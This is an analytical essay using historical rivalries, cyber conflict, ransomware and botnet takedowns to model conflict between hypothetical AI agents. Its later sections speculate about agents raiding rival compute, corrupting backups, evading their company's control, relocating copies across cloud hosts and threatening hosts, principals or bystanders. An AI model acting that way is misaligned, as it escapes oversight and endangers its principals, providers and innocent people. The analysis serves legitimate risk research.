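A rivalry between two states can last 20 years only if both survive that long. Every enduring rivalry is therefore a case in which neither side eliminated the other, whether or not survival affects the wish to fight.

Pairs that settle early are missing from the list too. Suppose 100 pairs of states have a serious dispute, and no state can eliminate its opponent. If 90 pairs settle within ten years, only the other 10 can become enduring rivals. A researcher who studied just those 10 would wrongly conclude that such states fight for decades.

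Looking at all neighboring states avoids some of this problem. In 2025, about 80 percent of neighboring pairs had never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their latest one at least 20 years earlier. Another 7 percent, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had involved military threats or force within the past 20 years. Very few of these states could expect to absorb their neighbor. If being unable to eliminate a neighbor were enough to cause chronic conflict, such conflict should be far more common.

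Being unable to eliminate a rival therefore seems to permit long conflict more than cause it, so something else has to prolong the dispute. The 80 percent figure overstates how easily rivals make peace, because it includes neighbors that never had much to fight about. Since A and B both want the cluster, a better comparison would include only pairs of states that wanted the same thing.

Two states that have gone two decades without a territorial dispute very rarely start a new one, perhaps because a settled border makes it clear whose laws apply and where to pay taxes, and encourages trade. But these pairs may also have been the least hostile to begin with.

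### Conquest after 1945

The period after 1945 is a rough natural experiment, because absorbing another state and keeping it became much harder. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now, so at the same rate per state, the world today would lose roughly one a year.

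Conquests that eliminated a state became rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 but failed. Fazal also counts some occupations that followed American invasions, such as those of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States did not change their borders.

Even before 1945, elimination was often temporary. About half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 later came back, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Poland was gone for more than a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned it, while Kuwait was free again within seven months. In the models of repeated conflict, a conqueror as patient as most governments might well attack a rival if it would be gone for a century, but not if it would be back within a year.

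*State Death* (Fazal 2007) credits much of the decline in conquest after 1945 to a norm against it that the United States upheld. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes this, using a more comprehensive list of attempts. Altman agrees that attempts to conquer whole states declined, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. The method changed most. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied a large territory. More recent challengers tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, a strategy called the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

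Altman found no decline in seizures of small places, although a norm against taking territory should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones. He concludes that the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. The Economist reports a consistent pattern in his data. Excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none.

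Altman's explanation, fear of a larger fight, would apply to A and B more easily than Fazal's, which depends on a norm. A norm needs a community that will enforce it, and two AI agents might not belong to one, but fear of a larger fight could restrain them without outside help. Altman's explanation predicts that A would take unguarded machines at the edges and leave B's main data stores alone.

Such seizures still risk war. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which summarizes Altman's book *Taking Territory*, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. The book covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024.

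The territory that states try to seize is not always worth much. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain attempts to seize it. They think actors more often take territory to be seen taking it, and trace many cases to officers hoping to advance their careers. Copies of an AI agent have no careers, but they might have a similar reason to raid a rival if developers rewarded them for visible successes against it.

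Large attacks became rarer after 1945, a period when states were rarely eliminated, but the data do not show why. Nuclear weapons, growing trade and American power all arrived or expanded at about the same time, and each could have reduced conquest on its own.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022, eight years after annexing Crimea, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an extract from a later essay by Fazal, calls the invasion an outlier among recent violations because Russia tried to capture an entire country. One case barely changes the average rate of such attempts over 80 years, but it shows that they can still happen, and a Russian success could encourage others.

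Russia's attempt to take all of Ukraine quickly failed, and a long war followed. In January 2026, Mappes and Stepanenko wrote in *Nearly four years into war Russia has gained little* that Ukrainian lines were holding and that Russian advances were slow and came with heavy losses. By July, RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* argued that Ukraine was winning by attrition, although most observers had assumed that attrition would favor Russia, which has three times the population. Both are opinion pieces, and the first openly argues for more pressure on Moscow. Neither describes Russia as close to eliminating Ukraine.

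Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest recent evidence against the idea that conflict stays limited when a state is hard to eliminate. Fazal wrote in the first months of the war that Vladimir Putin's expectations about Ukrainian resistance "seem to have been way off the mark". A state's ability to survive deters an attempt to eliminate it only if the attacker expects it to survive. Similarly, if AI system A wrongly believed that it had found all of system B's copies, it might launch an all-out attack that would make no sense against an opponent it knew would recover.

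### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan became separate states in 1947 and went to war over Kashmir within months. A ceasefire took effect at the start of 1949 and left the territory divided. The two states have had a militarized dispute in around 70 percent of the years since independence and have fought four wars.

In 1965 Pakistan sent infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping to start an uprising. India responded by attacking across the international border toward Lahore. After several weeks of heavy fighting, the two sides accepted a ceasefire and returned to roughly their earlier positions.

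In the 1971 war, Indian forces helped East Pakistan, where more than half of all Pakistanis lived, become independent as Bangladesh, and took about 93,000 prisoners. Pakistan survived but permanently lost a large part of its resources. In 1972 the two governments agreed to settle their differences peacefully and to respect a Line of Control in Kashmir. They did not fight another war until 1999.

The pause did not settle the dispute between India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the next spring India discovered Pakistani troops in mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. Pakistan had seized nearly empty, ungarrisoned land, the kind of fait accompli Altman describes. India retook most of the posts but kept its forces on its side of the Line of Control.

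Later crises followed attacks by militants. India massed troops after an attack on its parliament in December 2001, and a ceasefire in 2003 brought several quieter years. In 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan after a suicide bombing in Kashmir. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched missiles at targets in Pakistan on May 7. Four days of strikes, drone attacks and air combat ended in a ceasefire on May 10.

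India and Pakistan maintained some cooperation even while fighting. Their 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers outlasted the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, though India suspended its participation after the Pahalgam attack. In 2026 Kashmir was still divided along much the same line as in 1949.

The conflict between India and Pakistan has been chronic but limited, with the major exception of the 1971 war. But it is weak evidence about agents that cannot destroy each other. Since 1998, each country has been able to threaten the other with nuclear catastrophe, which may explain much of their restraint at Kargil and afterwards. The 1965 war is a better comparison in this respect because neither country had nuclear weapons. It was larger than any of the clashes since 1998, which suggests that those clashes might also have been larger without nuclear weapons.

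### Why some civil wars last

In a civil war, the two sides usually have to live in the same country afterwards, and rebels in remote areas can be almost impossible to eliminate. Fearon examined civil wars since 1945 in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (2004). Wars that began as coups or popular revolutions in the capital tended to be short, as did wars against colonial rule. The longest wars included those in which an ethnic minority in an outlying region fought state-supported migrants from the country's dominant group. Wars in which rebels funded themselves with contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca also lasted a long time.

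In a coup, one side can quickly win everything by taking the capital. Rebels on the periphery seldom have that chance, and the government seldom has a decisive way to defeat them. Yet Fearon does not think military deadlock alone explains why these wars last so long, because after years of stalemate both sides should see that a deal would be better.

His explanation is a commitment problem caused by changes in the government's strength. A government that is weak this year may offer a region self-rule, but it will be tempted to take back self-rule when it recovers. The rebels know this, so they keep fighting while they have the advantage. The problem is worse when the government has a lasting interest in the region, for example as land for settlers, or when either side can earn money during the war, which makes continued fighting easier to bear.

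A and B could get into the same position. If A lost half its machines and offered B most of the cluster's hours for the next ten years, B would expect A to break the agreement once A had rebuilt. An agent that kept earning money during a conflict, by selling services or stealing computing time, could also fight longer.

Outsiders can prolong a civil war too. Fazal cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who argued that the norm against conquest contributed to "never-ending wars". Leaders who could no longer take a neighbor's territory intervened in its civil war to weaken it, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. So when conquest becomes harder, some conflict may shift into civil wars, which a count of wars between states does not include.

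### Weighing the three answers

Chronic conflict affects a small minority of the states that cannot eliminate each other, typically where an important dispute remains open and neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. These few rivalries account for a large share of wars.

Most fighting over territory between states since 1945 is best described as limited conflict. Challengers have mostly taken small areas and tried to stop there, though the war in Ukraine shows that this restraint is unreliable.

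It is harder to judge how often states hold back because fighting would be pointless. Attempts to conquer whole states have declined, as one would expect if leaders had concluded that conquest no longer benefits them, but peaceful neighbors may just have nothing to fight over. Even a war that turns out to be pointless can last for years. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988, hundreds of thousands of people died, and the border barely changed.

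### How states differ from AI agents

Leaders die or lose office, and a successor can abandon a rivalry without admitting a mistake. Anwar Sadat took over Egypt in 1970, fought another war against Israel, and made peace with it in 1979. An agent that kept the same aims forever would not provide that opportunity. But developers replace their models often, so a rivalry between today's agents might have more changes of leadership than one between states, which might make promises less durable.

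States also have fixed territory, so they can agree on a river or a ridge as a border, and both sides can see when someone crosses it. AI agents renting machines from the same cloud companies would have no such border, so a small violation would be harder to notice.

Relative power between states usually shifts slowly. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, whereas an agent growing by 30 percent a year would take less than three. An agreement between agents could therefore become outdated in a few years, long before habits of peace could form. A rivalry might also end much sooner because one side outgrew the other.

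States have often survived because allies helped them. An American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence, and foreign weapons and sanctions on Russia have helped Ukraine hold out. Two AI systems without such allies would have to rely on their own backups and money to recover.

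## Cyber conflict and criminal networks that recover from attack

Cyber conflict is the closest existing parallel to a conflict between AI agents because its targets are software and data, which victims can often restore from a backup, unlike lost territory, and because the same attackers return year after year.

In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers within hours to NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers had released in Ukraine. Maersk had about 150 copies of the directory that controls who can log in to its network, and each copy served as a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Starting from that copy, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. It estimated its losses at up to $300 million. Maersk's copies were all vulnerable to the same attack, as an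 AI agent's identical copies would be, and the company suffered large losses even though it survived.

### Incidents between rival states

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, started by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, is the best-known record of cyber operations between rival states. Version 2.0 contains 433 publicly known incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them. Another 28 percent are disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding, and 10.7 percent are degradations, which damage or destroy part of the target's networks or data.

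The researchers rate severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes mass death. No incident scored above 6, few scored 5 or 6, and 115 scored 4.

Victims almost never gave in. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* uses an earlier version of the dataset, with 272 operations, and counts 11 that produced even a temporary political concession. Most of these were American counterespionage campaigns that lasted years, and in all 11 the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. The number of concessions has hardly changed as the dataset has grown. A still earlier version, with 192 episodes, had a concession rate of 5.7 percent, or 11 concessions. Version 2.0 has more than twice as many incidents and a rate of 2.8 percent, or about 12.

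Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a review of a book based on the data, calls the 5.7 percent finding misleading. The rate may make cyberattacks look weaker than they are because it includes espionage, and a spy who copies a file usually isn't asking for a concession. Version 2.0 of the data has about 46 degradations and 12 concessions, so at most about a quarter of degradations led to a concession. Concessions also measure compellence rather than deterrence. If a state decided against an attack because it feared the response, there is no incident to count.

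Retaliation was also uncommon. Of the 272 operations, 89 (about a third) drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35, 25 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers. An attacker who expected this record to continue would set r in the deterrence inequality at about one third and L quite low, at least for cyber retaliation. Victims also responded with sanctions and criminal charges, which these figures leave out.

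The record contains only incidents that became public, and successful espionage often stays secret. Counts also depend heavily on definitions. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents' *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) lists 2,889 incidents since 2000. Still, an attack that killed many people or shut down a country for weeks would be hard to hide, so the absence of very severe incidents is probably real. Conflict between these rivals has been persistent but limited.

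### Two explanations for the constant low-level conflict

Some scholars think deterrence is the wrong idea for cyber conflict. Richard Harknett told C4ISRNET that deterrence is measured by the absence of action, whereas cyberspace is an environment of "constant action" (*Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*, 2017). He and Michael Fischerkeller had proposed an alternative, cyber persistence, in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Rivals' networks are always connected and software always has new flaws, so each side can keep looking for a way in, and a state that waits to punish attacks will fall behind.

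Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) argue in *Letter to the Editor* that a state should instead look for its own weaknesses before others exploit them, work its way into opponents' systems to learn their methods, and disrupt their operations early. In March 2022, for example, the FBI dismantled a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that Russia had not yet activated against American interests. They also argue that small operations matter because the gains accumulate. North Korea, for example, has used digital theft to help pay for its nuclear and missile programs. Small losses could add up for AI agents too, as in the growth example, where yearly raids left the victim with a small share of the total.

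Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke (2016), by contrast, argue in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* that deterrence explains why the attacks stay small. They think nuclear weapons limit how severe cyberattacks become, because an attack that wrecked a country's infrastructure might bring unacceptable retaliation.

With several colleagues, they proposed a way to test this. If attackers are more restrained where the defender is more willing to go to war, deterrence is working, and if they behave the same everywhere, it probably isn't. *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) compared Russia's conduct toward three neighbors. Estonia, a NATO member, suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007. Georgia, which NATO was unlikely to defend, was openly invaded in 2008. Ukraine fell in between, with Russia seizing Crimea and supporting separatists. In a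 dataset of 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018, those against NATO members were also less intense.

This supports the idea of a ceiling, though NATO members are also mostly richer and better governed than Georgia, and Russia may have wanted less from them. Delafield and colleagues also warned in January 2022 that as Ukraine got better at resisting low-level attacks, Russia might consider something larger. Russia launched its full-scale invasion the next month. It had other motives, but the sequence fits their warning that blocking small attacks can make large ones more attractive if nothing deters the large ones.

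Both groups accept that threats may deter a cyberattack as destructive as an armed attack. They disagree about whether threats deter less destructive attacks, and the evidence is inconclusive. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* finds it unclear whether deterrence measures have reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

If Lindsay and Gartzke are right, states hold back in cyber conflict because of each other's armies and nuclear weapons. Two agents that could not destroy each other would have no equivalent, so the behavior of states is poor evidence that A and B would also show restraint. To deter each other, A and B would need a substitute, such as the threat of cutting a rival off from chips or electricity for years.

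Another reason for restraint would apply directly to AI agents. The Cato Institute paper points out that an attack that destroys a network can also end the attacker's chance to spy on it. If A had hidden access to B's cluster, it could use that access once to wipe the machines or read B's plans for years, and a patient agent might prefer to keep reading.

Hidden access also makes threats less reliable. Lindsay and Gartzke explain that a state can't reveal that it has broken into a rival's nuclear command system, because the rival would repair the flaw. The rival therefore keeps relying on a deterrent that may not work. Similarly, A might secretly corrupt B's backups and attack, believing B would be gone for a year. B would have seen no reason to offer better terms or build new backups, because it thought it could return in a day.

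A also faces pressure to use such access before it disappears. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) cites the standard Cold War argument that vulnerable weapons make a crisis more dangerous because they invite attack. A software flaw is a very vulnerable weapon because one routine update by B can remove it. If A expected an update on Friday, it might have to choose on Thursday between attacking and losing the option.

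### Ransomware and backups

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* argues that much hostile behavior online is more like crime, which states deter only partly, so nuclear deterrence may be the wrong comparison. Ransomware is one such crime, and it shows what happens to a threat once victims can undo the damage.

In the original scheme, criminals break into an organization's network, encrypt its files, and sell the victim the key. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day its systems are down. Rebuilding from nothing would take 25 days and recovering with the key would take 10, so the key is worth up to $15 million. If the company has backups that restore everything in 11 days, the key is worth only $1 million.

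Gangs responded by looking for backups and destroying them before encrypting anything else. They also began stealing data first and threatening to publish it, a method known as double extortion. Backups don't protect a company from this threat because they can't make published data secret again. In November 2019 a gang called Maze published files from the security company Allied Universal, which had not paid, and other gangs soon copied the method.

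The threat to publish is weakened by the fact that the gang keeps a copy of the data. Suppose publication would cost the company 5 million dollars. If the company trusted the gang to delete the data, paying would be worth up to 5 million. If it thinks the data has a 60 percent chance of leaking even after it pays, paying is worth at most 2 million. As Schelling argued about assurances, a threat works only if compliance prevents the harm.

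Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims, reported that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 25 percent in late 2024 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In that last quarter, only 19 percent of victims paid when the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything. Victims were less willing to pay to prevent a leak even though a leak can't be reversed, perhaps because they doubted that the gang would keep the data private after being paid.

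Surveys by the security company Sophos suggest the opposite trend. Among organizations whose data had been encrypted, the share that paid a ransom rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 56 percent in 2024, then fell to 49 percent in 2025. The two companies count different cases. Sophos leaves out attacks that defenders stopped before encryption. If well-prepared organizations increasingly stop attacks early, those left in Sophos's figures will tend to have poor defenses and backups, and a larger share of them will pay. Coveware's cases are also unrepresentative because they come from victims who sought its help.

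Official figures show how much money victims pay but not what share of them pay. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network found that ransomware payments reported by American financial institutions fell from 1.1 billion dollars in 2023 to 734 million in 2024, while the number of reported incidents hardly changed. Backups can't explain all of such a sudden fall. Police also disrupted two of the largest gangs between December 2023 and February 2024, and governments had been warning victims for several years that paying a sanctioned gang could be illegal.

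Better evidence on backups comes from the Netherlands, where Tom Meurs and colleagues at the University of Twente studied several hundred attacks using police records and the files of a company that helps victims recover. Victims with usable backups were much less likely to pay. Those who did pay tended to pay more if the gang had also stolen data. Organizations with good backups probably have better security in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of backups, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

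Two AI agents with good backups, A and B, would probably make similar adjustments. A threat to wipe B's files would lose most of its force, so A might instead threaten to publish B's secrets, such as the flaws in its software or the passwords to its rented machines. B could change the passwords within minutes. It would be harder for B to deal with A publishing the model that all of B's copies run on, because anyone could then search that model for weaknesses, and B could not withdraw it. A would need to prove that it had deleted its own copy, which is very hard to do with software.

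### Police takedowns as temporary elimination

When police shut down a criminal network without catching the people who run it, the network often comes back. Three cases show how long recovery can take and what a network may lose in the meantime.

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used those servers to remove the software from the infected machines, leaving Emotet with no network. It returned in mid-November, about 290 days after the takeover, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers they already controlled. It sent large waves of malicious email in early 2022. That year Microsoft began blocking macros, the small programs inside Office documents that Emotet had relied on to infect computers. After several long pauses,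 Emotet went largely quiet in the spring of 2023. Microsoft's change may have done it more lasting harm than the police did.

In the earlier example with daily rounds, an absence as long as Emotet's would still allow disarmed peace between the more patient agents, whose limit was 469 days, but not between the less patient ones, whose limit was 46 days.

The ransomware gang LockBit supplied software and a website for publishing stolen data to partners called affiliates, who carried out attacks and gave it a share of the ransom. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other agencies seized LockBit's servers and used its own website to publish information about the gang. The NCA also announced that some of the data on LockBit's systems belonged to victims who had paid, so payment had not guaranteed deletion. LockBit had a new website running within five days.

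LockBit's business recovered much more slowly. In May 2024 the NCA reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain by 73 percent. Governments also named the Russian they believed to be LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him, which made it riskier for victims to pay. LockBit kept listing victims, but according to the NCA it was exaggerating its activity. In May 2025 an unknown intruder broke into its systems and published its negotiations with victims. A new version of its software appeared that September, and security researchers soon linked it to new attacks.

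The models' restoration time, k, is therefore hard to measure even after the fact. LockBit was back online in five days, but three months later it had recovered only a fraction of its partners. For an AI agent, the better measure would be the time until it could compete for the cluster again, which could depend on whether suppliers and customers still trusted it.

The third case, Lumma, was a program for stealing passwords that its makers rented to other criminals. In May 2025 Microsoft, with help from the US Justice Department and Europol, seized or blocked about 2,300 of Lumma's internet addresses. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the preceding two months. By July the security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity was close to its earlier level. In the autumn someone, possibly a competitor, published names and personal details of people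 said to run Lumma, and many customers moved to a rival program called Vidar. But by early 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported new large-scale Lumma campaigns.

These cases are well known partly because the networks came back. The ransomware gang Hive never returned under its own name after the FBI seized its servers in January 2023, although a later gang used much of its code. Even permanently eliminating a network may not help the victims much if others take over its work. Some of LockBit's affiliates joined other gangs, and Lumma's customers went to Vidar. If A disabled B, a third agent might likewise hire B's suppliers and take its customers, and A's attack would then have benefited that agent instead of A.

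### Criminals can be arrested

Hackers and officials have bodies, families and bank accounts. A criminal who loses every server can still go to prison, and the fear of being identified seems to have hurt Lumma at least as much as the loss of its addresses. An AI agent isn't vulnerable in quite the same way, although the people who work for it or rent machines to it are. But criminals still remember what they know after police take their computers, while an agent that lost its stored memory would have no such backup.

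The contests between police and gangs are also one-sided. LockBit could not shut down the FBI, and the police had little to fear from retaliation, so these cases provide evidence about recovery but little about mutual deterrence. The conflicts between states are mutual, but both sides also face the threat of war.

The threat of losing a reputation may carry over better to AI agents. LockBit could replace its servers in days because it could buy new ones, but it had to earn back the confidence of its affiliates. A new name would have hidden its past from some of them, but it would also have left LockBit without a record of paying its partners. An AI agent that depended on other agents for machines or money would face the same choice between keeping a damaged name and starting over under a new one.

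Conflict between AI agents could move much faster. Police spent months or years preparing each of these operations, and afterwards the networks usually had weeks to rebuild. AI agent A could watch for the first sign that its rival B had returned and attack again within minutes. B might then never recover, even with working backups, unless it could restart somewhere A was not watching.

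## Cases of threatening an opponent's hosts, sponsors and aims

An AI agent, A, that survives every attack may still depend on others who are easier to hurt, as the ransomware group LockBit depended on its affiliates. A's opponent, B, could threaten the companies or states that host A, the principal A works for, or the outcome A is working toward. Governments have tried similar threats against armed groups they could not eliminate, with mixed results.

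### Hosts

The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili use the term triadic coercion for a state's threats or attacks against another state to make it act against an armed group in its territory. Their 2018 book *Triadic Coercion* examines how Israel used this strategy over seventy years against Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority. They conclude that it can work only if the host government is united enough to decide to act and strong enough to carry out the decision. States usually prefer weak adversaries, but a weak host often cannot do what the coercer demands.

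Within a decade, Egypt went from being a host too weak to stop attacks on Israel to one strong enough to stop them. In the early 1950s, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and some attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. In Pearlman and Atzili's account, two successive Egyptian regimes wanted the attacks to stop but lacked the police and the authority in Gaza to stop them. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime was much stronger at home, and he had seen that he could not win a war with Israel. Egypt then prevented attacks from its territory.

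Let P be the punishment a host will suffer unless it stops the group, f the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and k what trying costs it. The host has a reason to try if

fP > k

Suppose the punishment, P, is 100 and the host's loss from trying to comply, k, is 30. A host with an 80 percent chance of success expects to avoid a loss of 80 by trying. That is more than k, so it tries. A host with a 20 percent chance expects to avoid only 20, so it does nothing and takes the punishment. If the coercer doubles P, the weak host will try, but it will still fail four times out of five. Bombing its roads and power stations may further reduce its chance of success, f.

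Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon is an example of a coercer neglecting f. After Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, Israel bombed Lebanon and demanded that its government take responsibility. Pearlman and Atzili report that the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps. When a minister asked whether the government in Beirut could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly said this was not his business. Israel also attacked the Amal movement, a rival of Hezbollah whose leader had reportedly offered to stay neutral. Pearlman and Atzili attribute such choices to a strategic culture in which leaders value force for its own sake and as a way to restore deterrence.

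They also compare the war with the years before it, when Hezbollah's attacks killed about four Israelis a year. The war killed 165, about as many as forty years of attacks would have killed at the earlier rate. They acknowledge that the rate might have changed without a war.

Even if a host complies and expels an armed group, the group may move to another country. In 1970 and 1971 King Hussein of Jordan drove out the Palestinian armed groups, which threatened his own rule. Many of the fighters went to Lebanon, where the government was weaker.

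### Cloud providers and states as hosts of an agent

A large cloud provider can close an account in seconds, but it first has to find the ones A uses. A may rent machines through dozens of front companies and run work that looks like any other customer's. If the provider closes the wrong accounts, it loses honest customers. A threat from B would not make the search easier, so B might achieve more by giving the provider evidence of which accounts are A's.

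A can also threaten its host, so k includes the damage A would do if the provider tried to stop it. Suppose A's rent is worth 5 to the provider and A could do another 60 in damage before losing its last machine. If the provider has an 80 percent chance of stopping A, B would have to threaten a loss of more than 81 to make the provider act. States could send police or cut the power, but if a state's hospitals and tax offices ran on A's services, stopping A might also stop them.

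The few companies that own most of the world's AI compute could probably withstand A, but they could also withstand threats from B, which may rent from them. Small providers are easier to frighten but less able to find and remove A. A could also move its copies elsewhere, as the fighters from Jordan did, so B would have to persuade each new host.

B could also coerce the target through a third party on which the target depends. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) gives two successful examples. In 1938 Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia, and in 1973 the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel. Each victim faced pressure from a more powerful state whose support it needed, and neither was a weak host. A small cloud provider would be in a similar position if its chip supplier threatened to stop deliveries.

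### Principals and sponsors

A threat to A's principal can restrain A if A cares what happens to the principal or if the principal can order A to hold back. Suppose B can inflict a loss of 80 on A's company. If A treats the company's losses as its own, L is 80. If A cares only about winning the cluster, the threat gives it no reason to hold back, but the company's managers may still order it to.

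Neither route exists if A has escaped the company's control and no longer pursues its aims. Hurting the company then punishes people who can't stop A, and A may not notice. B may also be unable to tell whether A has escaped. A company that can still recall its agent has a reason to claim it can't. If B accepts such claims, other companies will make them too, but if B rejects them all, it will punish some companies that are telling the truth.

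Sponsors may be easier to deter than the agent they support. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) points out that financiers are sometimes less committed than fighters, and recommends threatening retaliation early in the preparation of an attack, when success is still uncertain and a smaller punishment is enough. In the invented example, A's raid has a 60 percent chance of success just before it starts, and B must threaten an expected loss of more than 50. Months earlier, a sponsor with the same stakes might put the chance at 20 percent. Its expected gain would then be 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so an expected loss of just over 10 would deter it.

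### Threatening people who are not to blame

Threats against a company can affect its employees and customers, and threats against a state can affect its whole population. Trager and Zagorcheva note that a government could threaten terrorists' families or communities without finding the terrorists themselves. They add only a warning that this could well rally support for the terrorists' cause. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that sufficiently brutal threats could deter terrorists, but that its own humanity and idealism prevent the United States from making them. The two sources disagree about whether such threats would work, and a government that respected civilians could not test this safely.

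Many of these threats are illegal. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, bans reprisal attacks on civilians and threats of violence meant primarily to spread terror among them. The Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) forbids collective punishment of the civilians it protects, such as those under occupation. Outside war, a company whose agent threatened people to win a computing cluster could face prosecution for extortion. But these laws restrain B only if someone can enforce them against B or its principal.

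Threatening people is useless as well as wrong if they have no influence over A and A doesn't care about them. The case is harder if A cares deeply about people, because threats against innocent people would then be effective. A well-meaning agent could therefore put people in danger by caring about them.

Legal liability also puts pressure on principals, but a court has to establish who was responsible, and compensation usually depends on the harm done, whereas a rival can make threats without either safeguard. Liability also gives an operator a reason to supervise its agent before any conflict begins. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt asks who should be liable if a user tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website and the agent causes harm. If only the user or only the developer is liable, the other has less reason to take care, whether in giving instructions or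 in making the agent safe.

A 2024 European Union directive extends no-fault liability for defective products to software, though it compensates individuals rather than companies such as B's. Under European law, an online host can generally be held liable for users' illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. A similar rule for hosts of AI agents would avoid punishing a provider that had no way to find A. Liability would still do little against an operator that has no assets or is in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

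### Deterring terrorists through their political aims

Trager and Zagorcheva answer three common objections to deterring terrorists: that they are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that nobody can find them. They argue that terrorist groups usually choose means that serve their goals, and that deterrence requires only that the groups give enough weight to what they could gain or lose. Members of a highly committed group may accept death or prison but still avoid a small risk to their cause. A powerful state can often set back that cause without finding the members, for example by helping the government the group is fighting.

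Threatening an opponent's aims works only if the two sides' aims are not exactly opposed. Many groups with international ties care most about a local conflict in which a distant power has little stake. The power can offer to stay out of that conflict if the group refuses to help more dangerous organizations, and threaten to intervene if the group helps them.

The main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which sought self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. In 2000 the Philippine army captured its main base, but the group fought on. It had also trained foreign militants and worked with al-Qaida and the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiah. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organizations, and the Philippine government was willing to meet some of the group's demands. In November 2002 the MILF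 promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the army intelligence on another group, Abu Sayyaf. In 2003 the American ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid if the group did not cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah.

Force alone achieved less against Abu Sayyaf. In 2002 about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred of its members. Its leadership remained largely intact and moved to another island, where the group planned new attacks.

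A concession deters only if the deterring side can withdraw it. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that releasing prisoners gives a state little leverage over a committed group, because the state can't take the release back. If B gives A computing time worth 297 all at once, A can use it and attack anyway. If B instead gives A hours worth 3 a day for as long as A stays out of the rest of the cluster, A would lose the future hours by attacking. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, those hours are also worth 297 to A, and B can stop them at any time.

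B could also have more rivals than it has the resources to punish. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, which could lead all of them to hold back.

### Selection and coding of the cases

Cases that test deterrence fairly are hard to find. A group that stays quiet may never have wanted to attack, while a group in an open crisis is probably harder to deter than most. Trager and Zagorcheva chose the MILF partly because it avoids both problems. It had worked with al-Qaida before, so it was evidently willing to do so, and pressure on it rose sharply after an event it did not cause.

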